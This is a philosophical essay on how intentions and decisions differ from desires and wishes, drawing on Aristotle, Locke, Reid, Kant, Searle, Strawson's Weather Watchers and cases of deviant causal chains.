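# Why a decision differs from a desire: intention, goal-directedness and the power to bring about what one decides on

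## Desire, intention and decision: what the words mean

Suppose a woman wants fine weather on Saturday and a picnic in the park with her friends. She can decide to hold the picnic, but she can't decide that the weather will be fine. If she said she had, her friends would think she was joking. This difference doesn't depend on how strongly she wants each thing, since she may well care more about the weather than the picnic.

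Philosophers of action, who study what it is to act and to act for a reason, use cases like this to distinguish desires from intentions and decisions. People want many things that they can do nothing about. Intending something, or deciding on it, seems to require some connection to what the person can bring about, and philosophers disagree about what that connection is and how strict it is. The disagreement also matters to decision theorists, who have to say which things count as a person's options, and to researchers studying goal-directed behaviour in animals or machines, who have to say how pursuing an outcome differs from merely favouring it.

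### The terms

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so, and it can be about anything, including things the person cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) mentions wishing never to have been born and, as a more far-fetched possible example, desiring that pi be a rational number. A wish is a desire for something the person believes is out of her power. A woman who wants fine weather, for example, is wishing for it if she believes she cannot influence the weather. Some theorists hold that wishes are related to desires but are not desires themselves, and Kant included a causal power in his definition of the faculty of desire. But in everyday English people can "want" things they cannot influence, and the definition here follows that usage.

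"Wanting" also has to cover cases where someone is motivated to do something but has no appetite for it. A man who visits a tedious relative out of duty may truthfully say that he doesn't want to go. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers of intention agree that intending to do something entails wanting to do it, in the sense of "want" that goes with trying to get. The dutiful visitor does want to go in that sense. An intention therefore involves a desire, and the remaining question is what else it involves.

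An intention is a commitment to doing something or bringing something about. Michael Bratman, whose work in the 1980s shaped the present debate, explained this commitment by what an intention does. It controls the person's conduct when the time comes, she tends to keep it without reopening the question, and she reasons from it about means. Once the woman intends to hold the picnic, she stops considering whether to hold it and works out who will bring the bread. Even her strongest desire need not have that effect. People also speak of the intention *with which* someone acts (she buys bread with the intention of making sandwiches) and of doing a thing intentionally. Intention for the future is the easiest to contrast with desire, because a person can have it before she has begun to act.

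A decision is the act of forming an intention, usually at the end of deliberation. The decision happens at a particular time, but if someone decides on Wednesday evening to do something on Saturday, the intention lasts until Saturday unless she drops it. Many intentions arise without a decision. Someone who sees a friend across the street and waves intends to wave, but she has not first decided to.

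A person aims at a goal when she is set on it and guides her conduct towards it, without the full commitment of an intention. Suppose the park has two picnic lawns, the council never lets one household have both, and the woman applies for both in the hope of getting one. On Bratman's view, she intends to try for each lawn, but she intends neither to get the first nor to get the second, since she knows she cannot have both. He calls what guides her attempts a "guiding desire". Hugh McCann objected that this adds intention-like states unnecessarily, and one could reply to Bratman by counting her aiming as intending. The word "aim" is still worth keeping, because a condition that holds for intentions may not hold for aims.

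### Direction of fit

One common way to sort mental states is by whether the mind or the world should change when the two disagree. The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), and Schmitz, Gollwitzer and Gottfried Seebaß spell it out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on intentions and their limits. A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, while a detective she has hired follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the husband's list has "bacon" on it and he comes home with ham, he can't fix the mistake by changing the word to "ham", because the mistake is in what he did. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man bought ham, the detective should change the word.

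Beliefs, like the detective's record, should match the world, and when they don't, the person should change the belief. Philosophers call this a mind-to-world direction of fit. Desires and intentions, like the shopper's list, are fulfilled when the world comes to match them, which is a world-to-mind direction of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, report the popular formula that beliefs "aim to track the world" while desires "aim to impose themselves onto the world". This is a figure of speech, since beliefs don't have aims, and Sobel and Copp argue that accounts of this type fail to explain the difference between belief and desire.

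Direction of fit alone cannot distinguish a desire from an intention, because both have the world-to-mind direction. In the picnic case, if it rains on Saturday, the woman's desire for sunshine goes unfulfilled, but she has made no mistake that she could correct by ceasing to want it. If the picnic falls through, her intention goes unfulfilled in the same sense.

Schmitz and Gollwitzer tie the direction of fit to a direction of causation. On their view, facts cause beliefs, whereas practical attitudes such as intentions cause what they are about. The woman's intention may well cause the picnic, but her desire for sunshine will not cause the sunshine, and that does not make it defective as a desire. If intention and desire do differ in kind, causation is a more promising way to explain the difference than direction of fit.

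### Wish and choice in Aristotle

Aristotle drew this contrast in the fourth century BC, arguing in *Nicomachean Ethics* that choice is not a kind of wish. People can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but anyone who claimed to choose them would seem silly. People can also wish for things that depend wholly on someone else, such as the victory of a particular actor or athlete, but they choose only what they think their own efforts could achieve. Aristotle adds that wish relates more to ends and choice to means. For example, we wish to be healthy, and we choose the acts that will make us healthy.

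His account of deliberation helps to explain the restriction. He observes that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. The doctor takes that end for granted and asks what would produce it, then what would produce *that*, and so on until he reaches something he can do himself, which is where he starts acting. If the plan requires something impossible, such as money he has no way of getting, he abandons it. A search of this kind never arrives at anything a person could do about droughts, rains or the solstices. For the same reason, no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, and nobody chooses to have sacked Troy, because the past cannot be changed.

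Aristotle concludes that choice is "deliberate desire of things in our own power". Things in our power include, in a sense, what our friends can do for us, since the initiative lies with us. A picnicker may therefore choose to have sandwiches that a friend will make.

Aristotle's contrast between wish and choice still applies to desire and decision, although his terms do not match the modern ones exactly. "Wish", in W. D. Ross's translation, is not limited to what is out of reach, since a man may wish for his own health and then act to improve it. "Choice" is narrower than "decision", because it always follows deliberation and concerns means.

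### Will and desire in Locke and Reid

John Locke made the same point about the will in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where he wrote that a man might prefer flying to walking, "yet who can say he ever wills it?" For him, volition is the mind's exercise of the control it takes itself to have over some part of the body. Later in the chapter, in the IntraText version, he argues that will and desire can even oppose each other. A man obliged to plead a cause may hope, while he is speaking, that his listener will not give in. Another man has gout and wants the pain gone, but he fears that removing it would drive the illness to a more vital organ, so he never wills any act that might remove it. Both men could act on their desires but do not, whereas someone who wants to fly like a bird cannot will it because flying is not in his power.

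In *The Will*, an eighteenth-century essay that Jonathan Bennett later put into modern English, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (2004) stated two conditions on willing. First, the immediate object of the will must be an action of one's own, so a father can desire, but not will, that his children behave well. Second, the person must believe that the action is in his power. Reid wrote that a man may desire to visit the moon but cannot will it while he knows he has no way to get there. A madman might try, but only if his madness had first convinced him that he could. Philosophers today debate several conditions descended from Reid's: that one can intend only one's own actions (the own action condition), only what one believes one can control (the control condition), or only what one takes one's intending to settle (the settle condition).

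### Four readings of the efficacy requirement

All three writers accept something like an *efficacy requirement*, on which a person can intend or decide on something only if intending it can bring it about, or only if the person believes it can. These are different requirements, and Aristotle states both. He says in one sentence that a man chooses only what he *thinks* he could achieve, but he ends the discussion by defining the object of choice as something that *is* in our power.

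On the **power reading**, an intention must in fact be able to bring about what is intended. Suppose the council has closed the park for Saturday and the woman has not heard. On this reading, she does not intend to hold a picnic there, even if she says she does and has bought the bread. She only believes that she intends it, and if she learned of the closure, she would also learn that she had been wrong about her own intention. The view that willing something implies an actual ability to achieve it goes back to Hobbes, among others, according to Schmitz and Gollwitzer.

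The **belief reading** requires only that the agent believe her intending can bring about what she intends, whether or not it can. On this reading, the woman who has not heard about the park does intend the picnic. Reid gives a starker example, in which a man loses the power of speech through a stroke in his sleep, wakes, and tries to speak. According to Reid, the man wills to speak because he still thinks he can. The two readings would also disagree if his speech came back one night and he went on believing it gone, since he would then have the power without the belief.

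This reading might require the agent to believe that she *will* succeed, or only that she *can*. Donald Davidson required less than either, namely that a person's beliefs be consistent with her doing the thing. She cannot intend what she believes impossible, but she can intend to do something even if she doubts she will succeed. Reid seems to have required more. His stroke patient, having learned that some people recover, may now and then make an effort to speak, and Reid says that he wills only to test whether he can. By Davidson's standard the patient could intend to speak, since he no longer thinks it impossible.

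A third version, the **content reading**, makes the efficacy part of what the intention represents. John Searle holds that an intention's content refers to the intention itself as a cause, so the woman intends that the picnic take place *because of this very intention*. He says the same of the intention in the action itself. When she lifts the basket, part of that intention's content is that her arm moves because of it. David Velleman's early theory is similar, since it describes intentions as expectations that bring about their own fulfilment and represent themselves as doing so. On the content reading, a mistaken person can still intend, but she cannot carry out her intention because the causal link it represents does not exist. The reading alone does not settle whether someone could represent her intention as the cause of something while believing that it could not be.

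On the **rational reading**, finally, it is irrational, but not impossible, to intend what one believes is beyond one's influence. This reading is modelled on Bratman's theory that a person's intentions ought to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. Someone who knows that she cannot affect the weather but intends to bring about sunshine anyway really has that intention, and is open to criticism for it. On the belief reading, nobody can intend what she believes impossible, so nobody could break a rule against doing so.

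The sentence "I have decided that it will be sunny" sounds wrong on all of these readings. It may sound wrong because nobody has the power to make it sunny, because the speaker cannot seriously believe that she has it, because she would have to represent her own intention as moving the clouds, or because only a muddled person would form such an intention. Aristotle's remark that a man who claimed to choose the impossible would seem silly has some of the same ambiguity, although he also says flatly that choice cannot relate to impossibles. The oddity of the sentence is therefore good evidence that intention differs from desire, but it does little to show how they differ.

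## Whether desire needs any power to act

The picnic example assumes that a woman can want sunshine while knowing that she can't bring it about. Most people would accept this. But on one widely held view, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about, and anyone who holds that view has to explain what her wanting sunshine consists of.

### Wanting and trying to get

Anscombe wrote that the "primitive sign of wanting" is "trying to get". If a man says he wants a mango but walks past a bowl of them every day, with nothing to stop him taking one, his friends will start to doubt him. Anscombe was concerned with wanting that leads to action or explains it, and she left fruitless yearnings aside, so her remark does not rule out yearning for what is out of reach. *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond, 1981) reports her second condition, that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect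 of some good". Meeting this condition takes no power to act, since a woman can see sunshine as good for her picnic however little she can do about it.

Two conceptions of desire correspond to these two remarks. On the evaluative conception, to desire something is to see it as good in some way, so we can desire things that are out of reach. On the motivational conception, desire is essentially a state of being moved to act. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call the motivational conception the main "dogma" about desire because philosophers often presuppose it and rarely defend it in detail. They count Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith among those who hold it.

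The simplest motivational theory treats desire as a disposition, a tendency that shows itself under certain conditions, as salt dissolves when put in water. To desire a state of affairs *p* is to be disposed to act so as to bring *p* about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Janet, who craves a mango but has run out and won't go shopping for one. She isn't trying to get a mango, but she would if it were more convenient. The simple theory wrongly implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Smith's more refined version therefore brings in belief, so that to desire *p* is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring *p* about.

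This refined theory does not require any real power. A man who dances for rain because he believes that dancing brings it counts as desiring rain, even though his dancing has no effect. The theory may require *believed* power, depending on how one reads "whatever actions one believes are likely to bring *p* about". The woman at the picnic believes that no action of hers is likely to bring sunshine. On a literal reading, she trivially meets the condition for desiring sunshine, since there is no such action that she fails to be disposed to take. But she also trivially meets it for rain, and would count as desiring everything she thinks is beyond her control. A dispositionalist has to avoid this result, either by denying that she desires sunshine at all or by saying that she *would* act if she believed that something would work.

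### Desires that no action could fulfil

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, lists desires that no action could help to fulfil: to fly like a bird, for the past to have gone differently, to know what it is like to be a bat, and for things to happen in the distant future or on other planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a further case from Timothy Schroeder, in which a person wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. This case is especially awkward for a dispositionalist because, even if she could win the vote by lobbying, that would not give her quite what she wanted.

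One response is that these attitudes are mere wishes, and wishes are not desires. Milligan concedes that some of them look like idle "wouldn't it be fun if" speculation. But bereaved people who want the dead person back, knowing that nothing can be done, are not speculating idly. A dispositionalist might point out that grief makes people do things, such as talking to a photograph. That doesn't help the refined theory, because the mourner doesn't believe that talking to the photograph will bring anyone back.

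Milligan sets bereavement aside because he wants an example of a desire that comes with no disposition to act. He imagines a man whose close friend has written a paper arguing that "Torter", a strange substance on a distant planet, is H2O. The man has no interest in distant planets, but he wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be H2O. Milligan says that this desire has a "borrowed seriousness", because the man's concern for his friend gives it a weight that Torter's chemistry alone would not. Since the man doesn't care about Torter for its own sake, he need not feel any frustration that would lead him to act.

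### The Weather Watchers

A dispositionalist could treat such cases as odd by-products in people who otherwise act on their desires all the time. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), described beings who never act on any. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post on a later reply to him, quotes the description. The Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires. But they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior", because they lack the physiology for it, and they are not even disposed to behave in any way. The argument that Strawson draws from them runs roughly as follows:

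1. If desiring something consists in being disposed to act so as to bring it about, then nothing could have a desire without having such a disposition.
2. The Weather Watchers are possible, and they have desires.
3. The Weather Watchers have no dispositions to act.
4. So desiring something does not consist in being disposed to act so as to bring it about.

The second premise is the questionable one, because Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers have desires and a dispositionalist can refuse to grant this. He attributes desires to them because of their feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that having desires requires consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. A Weather Watcher who wants sun would be pleased when the sun came out and disappointed when clouds covered it again. He also thinks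 some human beings may be in a similar position, if a brain injury has removed their dispositions to act but not their capacity to feel.

Strawson starts from an intuition that a theorist who begins from behaviour won't share. Elsewhere in the book he defines a mental being as one capable of experience, and he says there that he is expounding this intuition, not arguing for it. Some philosophers also object to explaining desire by pleasure, because pleasure is normally an *effect* of getting what one wants. But this objection doesn't help the dispositionalist much. Even if pleasure is only an effect of satisfied desire, a Weather Watcher's delight at the sun would still be evidence that it had wanted the sun. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the Weather Watcher story refutes the view that wanting is a disposition to act.

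Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who defend a dispositional theory, reply that the Weather Watchers have no desires. They add the condition, which Atheist Ethicist quotes, that if a person desires *p*, there must be at least one type of act that she does not think would fail to be conducive to *p*. The double negative makes the condition weak. Someone with no idea how to get what she wants can meet it, and only someone who is sure that nothing would help fails it. Even a Weather Watcher who has never thought about acts meets it, so the dispositional theory itself, not this condition, rules out the Weather Watchers' desires. The condition does rule out ordinary people's desires about the past and known impossibilities.

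Döring and Eker's condition about conducive acts also makes desires come and go implausibly, as does their claim that nobody can desire what she thinks is already so. Atheist Ethicist objects to that claim with a case from Graham Forbes, in which a woman wants God to exist and moves from doubt to belief and then to disbelief. It is more natural to say that she wanted the same thing throughout than that her desire vanished when she believed and returned when she stopped. Similarly, suppose a woman is sure that nobody can influence the weather, reads about cloud seeding and is unsure for a day, and then learns that the story was a hoax. On the condition about conducive acts, she desired sunshine only on that day. But she may well have been just as keen on it all week, while only her belief about means changed.

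### Dispositions that never show themselves

The other response is to accept the desires and find dispositions to go with them. A thing can have a disposition without ever meeting the conditions that would trigger it, as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On Milligan's view, a paralysed man is still disposed to reach for a drink, since he would try if he could, and he is frustrated partly because these dispositions lead to nothing. Perhaps a Weather Watcher is in the same position, and would act to bring sunshine if it had a body that could move and believed that some movement would work.

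Strawson blocks this reply by limiting what can count as a trigger. As Milligan states the limit, the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan points out that without such a limit, a heap of the chemicals that make up his body would share his disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it too would applaud if someone first organised it into him. The limit seems right, but it may not apply to the Weather Watchers. By "action" Strawson means overt behaviour, as distinct from things like mental arithmetic. If a Weather Watcher can do sums in its head, it can perhaps also pray silently, and one that came to believe that prayer brings sunshine might start praying. It would then already be an agent of a limited kind. Strawson could stipulate that his creatures have no mental acts either, but they would then be harder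 to imagine as intelligent.

Ordinary people with desires about the past are a harder case for Strawson's side, because they are already agents. Suppose a man wants his grandfather to have survived the war, but believes that nothing he could do, including praying, would make a difference. A dispositionalist can say that the man is already disposed to act, because he would do something if he came to believe it would help. Such a change of belief is not outlandish, since applauding at the end of an opera also depends on coming to believe that the opera has ended.

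Milligan thinks that this makes the idea of a disposition too broad. He argues that if any change of belief can be a trigger, Gandhi had a disposition to mass murder, since he would have tried to kill people if he had come to believe that killing them was desirable and that the time was right. Milligan therefore excludes two kinds of change from the triggers: changes in what the person believes desirable, and changes in which acts she believes would bring about what she desires. The Gandhi case supports only the first exclusion. A change in what Gandhi thought desirable would have made him a different sort of man, but learning a new way to get what one already wants doesn't change one's character. If Janet wants a mango and doesn't know that the corner shop sells them, she still seems disposed to buy one there once somebody tells her, but Milligan's second exclusion implies that she has no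 such disposition.

Milligan answers, following Strawson, that a person who would act if she learned of a means has only a disposition to *form* a disposition to act. He takes Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, to regard this distinction as a quibble. He replies that it matters in ethics, because someone with a vicious disposition is corrupt, while someone who would merely acquire one under certain conditions is at worst weak. That is a good reason to keep the distinction when blaming people, but it is less clear why a theory of desire could not use both kinds of disposition.

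The dispositionalist's reply has more trouble with mathematics and with Schroeder's committee. It isn't obvious what a woman would do if she believed that she could make pi a rational number, and her wanting pi to be rational doesn't seem to depend on there being an answer. In the committee case, she wants a vote that doesn't depend on her acts, so the belief that an act of hers would win the vote conflicts with what she wants. David Wall has nonetheless argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that dispositions exist even in cases like these, though reasonable people are unlikely to act on them. Even if he is right and every desire comes with some disposition, it would not follow that the desire *is* the disposition. The man would act to save his grandfather *because* he wants him to have survived, and Carolyn Morillo argues on similar grounds that desires must be distinct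 from the actions they explain.

### Kant on vain wishes

Kant defined the faculty of desire as a being's faculty for becoming, through its representations, "the cause of the reality of the objects of these representations". A representation is roughly an idea, so a person who desires a house has an idea of a house, and that idea can cause a house to exist. In 1788 August Wilhelm Rehberg, reviewing the *Critique of Practical Reason*, objected that wishing is a form of desire but cannot produce what the person wishes for.

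Englert (2017), in *Dutifully Wishing*, shows that Kant gave two answers. The first is in an introduction to the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* that he drafted around 1789 but did not publish. There he says that the definition describes how the faculty of desire works before anything deflects it. In a vain wish the faculty contradicts itself, but this does not refute the definition, just as people's prejudices do not refute the laws of logic. He adds that morality should warn people against such wishes, which novels encourage. This answer protects the definition only by treating every vain wish as a malfunction, but a mourner who wants her husband back does not seem to be malfunctioning.

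Kant left the note out of the first edition in 1790 and put a rewritten version, without the warning about novels, into the second edition of 1793. There he says that a person who wishes knows that her idea is inadequate to cause its object, but that every wish still *represents* the idea as a cause. He thinks this is especially clear in longing, and he also cites prayers to avert evils that seem unavoidable. On Englert's interpretation, Kant had come to think that wishes have some causal effect, because they lead people to strive for things they could not achieve by their own powers alone.

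The second answer, if correct, would be a problem for the content reading of the efficacy requirement, on which an intention represents itself as the cause of what it is about. Wishes would also represent themselves this way, so this feature could not distinguish intentions from desires. But Kant's claim is much more plausible for longing and prayer than for desires in general. The man who wants Torter to be H2O, for example, doesn't represent his desire as something that might make it so.

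### Desire as a kind

In both versions of the note, Kant also considers why human beings have vain wishes. In the draft he suggests that people commonly learn what their powers are only by trying them out, and in 1793 he calls the tendency to wish in vain part of a "beneficent arrangement of our nature". Ruth Millikan and David Papineau have defended a modern view that fits this suggestion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that desires are states with the biological *function* of producing action, whether or not a particular desire disposes anyone to act. Similarly, the function of a seed is to grow into a plant, even though most seeds never do.

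A functional theory also deals with a problem that Dennis Stampe raised for dispositional theories. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and that belief may cause him to serve that way. He is disposed to double-fault but has no desire to. The functional theorist can explain why, because producing double faults is not the function of such a belief. Desires about the past cause no special difficulty either. People have the capacity to form desires because it generally leads them to act, but it also produces some desires that they can do nothing about.

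The Weather Watchers remain a problem for the functional theory. Unless their ancestors could move, nothing would give their states the function of producing action, so a functional theorist would have to deny that they have desires. Schroeder's own theory is much more permissive, because it identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning, which even a creature that could neither move nor feel might have. Atheist Ethicist takes a middle position, on which the Weather Watchers could have desires but nobody would ever have reason to attribute any to them. That position is also consistent with Anscombe's remark, since a *sign* of wanting can be absent when the wanting is there.

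The case against helpless desires doesn't show that each desire must be able to bring about its object, or that the person must believe it can. Desire in general may well be tied to action, and people might have no concept of wanting if nobody ever tried to get anything, but this doesn't imply a requirement on each desire. Intention is different because the efficacy requirement applies to each intention separately. If the woman at the picnic claimed to *intend* sunshine, she couldn't defend her claim by pointing out that intentions in general lead to action.

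## Why luck can fulfil a desire but not carry out an intention

On a hot afternoon, a man wants to be soaked in cold water, and a neighbour loses her grip on a garden hose and drenches him. That fulfils his desire, as a cloudburst would have. Now suppose he had decided to soak himself and was walking to the pump when the water hit him. He is as wet as he meant to be, and may be as pleased, but he hasn't carried out his intention to soak himself.

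Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, gives a similar pair of cases. A desire for a glass of water requires only that the person get one, but someone who intends to lift his arm has not carried out that intention if somebody else hoists the arm with a rope and pulley. The psychologists Phillips, Baron-Cohen and Rutter (1998), in *Understanding Intention in normal development and in autism*, draw the same distinction with carrots. A woman who wants carrots doesn't mind whether she grows them or receives them as a present, but if she intends to grow carrots, receiving them as a present doesn't fulfil her intention.

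These comparisons are slightly unfair, because the desire and the intention in each have different objects. A woman who *wants* to grow carrots doesn't get what she wants from a present either. Suppose instead that she both wants and intends to have carrots in the house by Sunday, and a friend leaves a bag on her doorstep before she gets to the shop. Her desire and her intention now have the same object, but the present fulfils only the desire. She has not carried out her intention, though she no longer needs it. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, would say that the intention lacks executive success, because the carrots did not arrive through it.

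An intention succeeds only if it helps cause what the person intends, whereas a desire can be fulfilled without causing anything. Philosophers disagree about why intentions have this efficacy requirement. Some think that the intention's causal role is part of what the person intends, which is called the content reading. Others think that the requirement follows from the kind of state an intention is.

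### Intentions that refer to themselves

Searle explains the difference by an attitude's conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever must be so for the attitude to succeed. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, illustrates Searle's view with a man who wishes that his house be painted. His wish is satisfied if the house is painted, no matter who paints it or how. An intention is satisfied only if the intention itself also causes the result, which is why Searle calls intentions causally self-referential.

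Searle concluded that an intention has to produce its result in a special way after rejecting the simpler view that an intentional action is whatever satisfies an intention. A man may intend to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas, and succeed, without having performed an action of weighing 160 pounds. His intentional action was dieting or running.

*The content of intentions* (Pacherie, 2000) sets out his full account, which has two kinds of intention. A *prior intention* represents the whole action before it starts. An *intention in action* produces the bodily movement and lasts until the movement is over. People often have the second without the first, as when a philosopher deep in thought gets up and paces the room without having planned to. When a man plans to raise his arm, his prior intention has to cause an intention in action, which has to cause the arm to rise.

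Two medical cases illustrate the intention in action. William James described a patient with no feeling in one arm, whose doctor asked him to shut his eyes and raise it. Somebody held the arm down without his knowing, and when he opened his eyes he was surprised to find it hadn't moved. He had the intention in action and the experience of acting, but no movement. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield produced the reverse by applying an electrode to patients' brains. A patient's hand moved, and the patient felt it move but reported no experience of acting. If the patient had happened to want his hand to move at that moment, the electrode would have fulfilled his desire, but it could not have carried out an intention for him.

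Gilbert Harman defended a similar view with a shorter formula, that to intend to do A is to intend that one do A *because of that very intention*. The phrase "that very intention" refers to the intention without restating it, just as "This sentence" in "This sentence has five words" refers to the sentence without repeating all of it. The definition therefore does not go on forever, though it may look as if each intention must mention a further one.

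Searle supports his view with the general principle that the content of an attitude is the same as its conditions of satisfaction. The principle fits belief well. When a woman believes that it is raining, the content of her belief is that it is raining, and her belief is true only if it is raining. In the example of the man at the pump, getting wet is not enough for his intention to succeed, because the intention must also cause him to get wet. If the principle is right, this causal condition must be part of what he intends.

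### When the intention causes the result by the wrong route

Adding a cause to the content deals with the garden hose case, since the man's intention had no part in making the neighbour lose her grip, but not with cases in which an intention causes the intended result by accident. Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains.

Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. His desire to be rid of the man caused the man's fall, but he never chose to let go. Davidson raised the case as a difficulty for a theory he had helped to popularise, on which an action is behaviour caused by a suitable desire and belief.

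Pacherie observes that one can deny that this climber has an intention, unless an intention is just a desire and a belief. But a small change to the story gives him one. Suppose he has decided to let go as soon as he finds a firm foothold, and his horror at this decision makes his hands shake so badly that the rope slips at once. His intention to let go has caused the rope to leave his hands, but he hasn't carried out that intention.

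A defender of Harman's formula could answer that the climber didn't *do* anything, so he didn't let go because of his intention or because of anything else. That answer doesn't work for Roderick Chisholm's case of the nephew, who intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance and sets off by car for the uncle's house. The thought of what he is about to do agitates him so much that he drives too fast and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Running someone over is something a driver does, so the nephew killed his uncle, and he did so because of his intention to kill him. His case fits the formula exactly, even though the death was an accident and he might not learn until the next day that the pedestrian was his uncle.

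Searle's concept of intention in action helps explain both cases. The climber's fright loosened his hands without any intention in action to loosen them. The nephew had several intentions in action, such as to steer and to press the accelerator, but none was to hit the man in the road. In each case the prior intention led to the result without producing the right intention in action. Pacherie calls this only a partial answer, because it leaves open how a prior intention and an intention in action must be connected.

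In another of Davidson's examples, the causal chain deviates later, after the agent has acted. A gunman shoots at his enemy and misses badly, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman's prior intention leads to the right intention in action, and his finger moves on the trigger just as he meant it to, but the death does not come about as he planned. Requiring the result to follow the agent's plan would exclude this case, but the match cannot have to be exact, because plans leave most details open and people carry out their intentions in spite of small departures from them. If the gunman aims at the heart and the bullet kills his enemy by cutting an artery in the neck, he has done what he set out to do. It is hard to say which departures matter without relying on the idea that some of them are deviant.

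Following the plan may not always be enough, either. Zaibert imagines Robert, who is flying from New York to Seattle in a small aeroplane. Robert calculates that he will be over Chicago, where Lisa lives, ninety minutes after take-off, and at that moment he drops a heavy stone out of the door. The stone kills her. The plan was senseless, but it worked exactly as he conceived it. Zaibert says that Robert has carried out his intention, but hesitates to say that he killed Lisa intentionally.

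The journal *Analysis* once set its readers a related puzzle, which Zaibert also discusses. Brown throws a die hoping for a six, and gets one. We don't say that he threw the six intentionally. Then he puts one live cartridge into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger, hoping to kill him. If the gun fires and Smith dies, we say Brown killed him intentionally, although the odds were the same. Zaibert's solution is that "intentionally" has a descriptive use and a blaming use, and that Brown killed Smith intentionally only in the blaming sense. If Zaibert is right, the word is a poor guide to whether someone has carried out an intention, because our views about blame affect when we use it.

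The cases of Robert and Brown also show that luck can enter in two places. The man at the pump, the climber and the nephew each got his result by luck, without doing what he had intended to do. Robert did what he had planned, but needed luck for it to work. Many ordinary intentions need some luck of Robert's kind, though much less of it. A woman who posts a letter relies on the van not catching fire, but nobody would say that she therefore failed to send the letter as she intended.

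These cases seem to lack *guidance*. On Searle's account, as Pacherie describes it, an intention in action starts a movement and then keeps directing and checking it until the end. Fright doesn't direct movement. If the climber's hands had begun to loosen too early for his purposes, his intention would not have tightened them again.

Guidance needn't involve effort. Ferrero points out that a person can achieve a goal just by watching events go his way and standing ready to step in, and he compares this to Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver going downhill. If the man on his way to the pump had seen the hose swinging towards him and stood still so that it would soak him, the soaking would have been his own doing, although he would have moved less than at the pump. Guidance doesn't settle every case, because nobody guides a bullet after it leaves the gun or a stone after it leaves the aeroplane.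 But it explains the climber and the nephew better than merely requiring that the intention be a cause.

### Whether the causal demand is part of what one intends

Alfred Mele argued against Searle and Harman that an intention doesn't need to refer to itself. A man who intends to clean his stove today has the stove in mind. His intention needs to have some effect if the stove is to get clean, but that doesn't show that he also intends it to have an effect. Mele rejects the principle that content and conditions of satisfaction are the same, at least for intentions. According to Ferrero, he leaves open whether the principle holds for beliefs and desires.

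A further objection is that self-referential content is too sophisticated. Small children intend to do things, but it is hard to believe that they all think of their own intentions as causes. Mele pressed this point, and Harman acknowledged the problem. David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and John McDowell made a similar complaint about Searle's account of both perception and intention. They agreed that an intention succeeds only if it plays a causal role, but denied that this role is part of its content.

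Searle replied that his critics had confused a theorist's description of a content with the way the agent has it in mind. A philosopher needs the words "this intention causes" to spell out what a child intends, but the child need not have the concept of a cause or any thought about her own intention. Pacherie accepts the distinction, but thinks Searle's case would be more convincing if he could say how the causal part is present to the agent, if not as a thought. For intentions in action, Searle can point to the experience of acting, which James's patient had and Penfield's lacked. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a woman who intends in March to repaint her kitchen in October.

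Ferrero goes further than Mele and rejects the principle in general. He thinks that Searle and others run together three questions that one can ask about an attitude:

- *What identifies it?* A belief that it will rain differs from a belief that it will snow because of what each is about.
- *When is it correct to have it?* Ferrero calls meeting this standard constitutive success. For beliefs the standard is truth. For desires it is whether the thing is desirable, whatever that turns out to mean.
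- *When has it achieved its goal?* This question arises only for what he calls executive attitudes, such as aiming and intending, which move a person towards a goal. They have executive success when the goal comes about through the attitude and not by a deviant route.

What identifies a belief is also what must be true for the belief to be correct. This doesn't hold even for an attitude as simple as assuming something. A treasurer may be right to assume, for the sake of a budget, that it will rain all summer, even if the summer turns out dry. What identifies a desire is what would fulfil it, but a desire can be correct even if nothing ever fulfils it. On Ferrero's view, these coincidences make Searle's principle look plausible, but there is no reason to expect one for every attitude. What identifies the woman's intention about the carrots is simply that there be carrots in the house by Sunday.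 That they get there through her intention is a condition of executive success, which applies to every intention because of what intentions are, so she doesn't have to include it in each one.

Her reaction to the bag on the doorstep supports Ferrero. If she had intended that carrots arrive *because of her intention*, then part of what she intended has not happened, and one would expect her to be somewhat disappointed. She isn't, and crosses carrots off her list. Some people do care how the result comes about, and Ferrero has a different formula for their intentions. His example is someone who intends to be at a party only by driving there, to show off a new car. That person would be annoyed to wake up and find that friends had carried him to the party in his sleep, whereas someone who only intended to be there wouldn't mind. Searle could reply that the woman isn't disappointed because her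 *desire* was only for carrots, and disappointment goes with desire. But then it is unclear what the extra content of her intention adds to her thinking.

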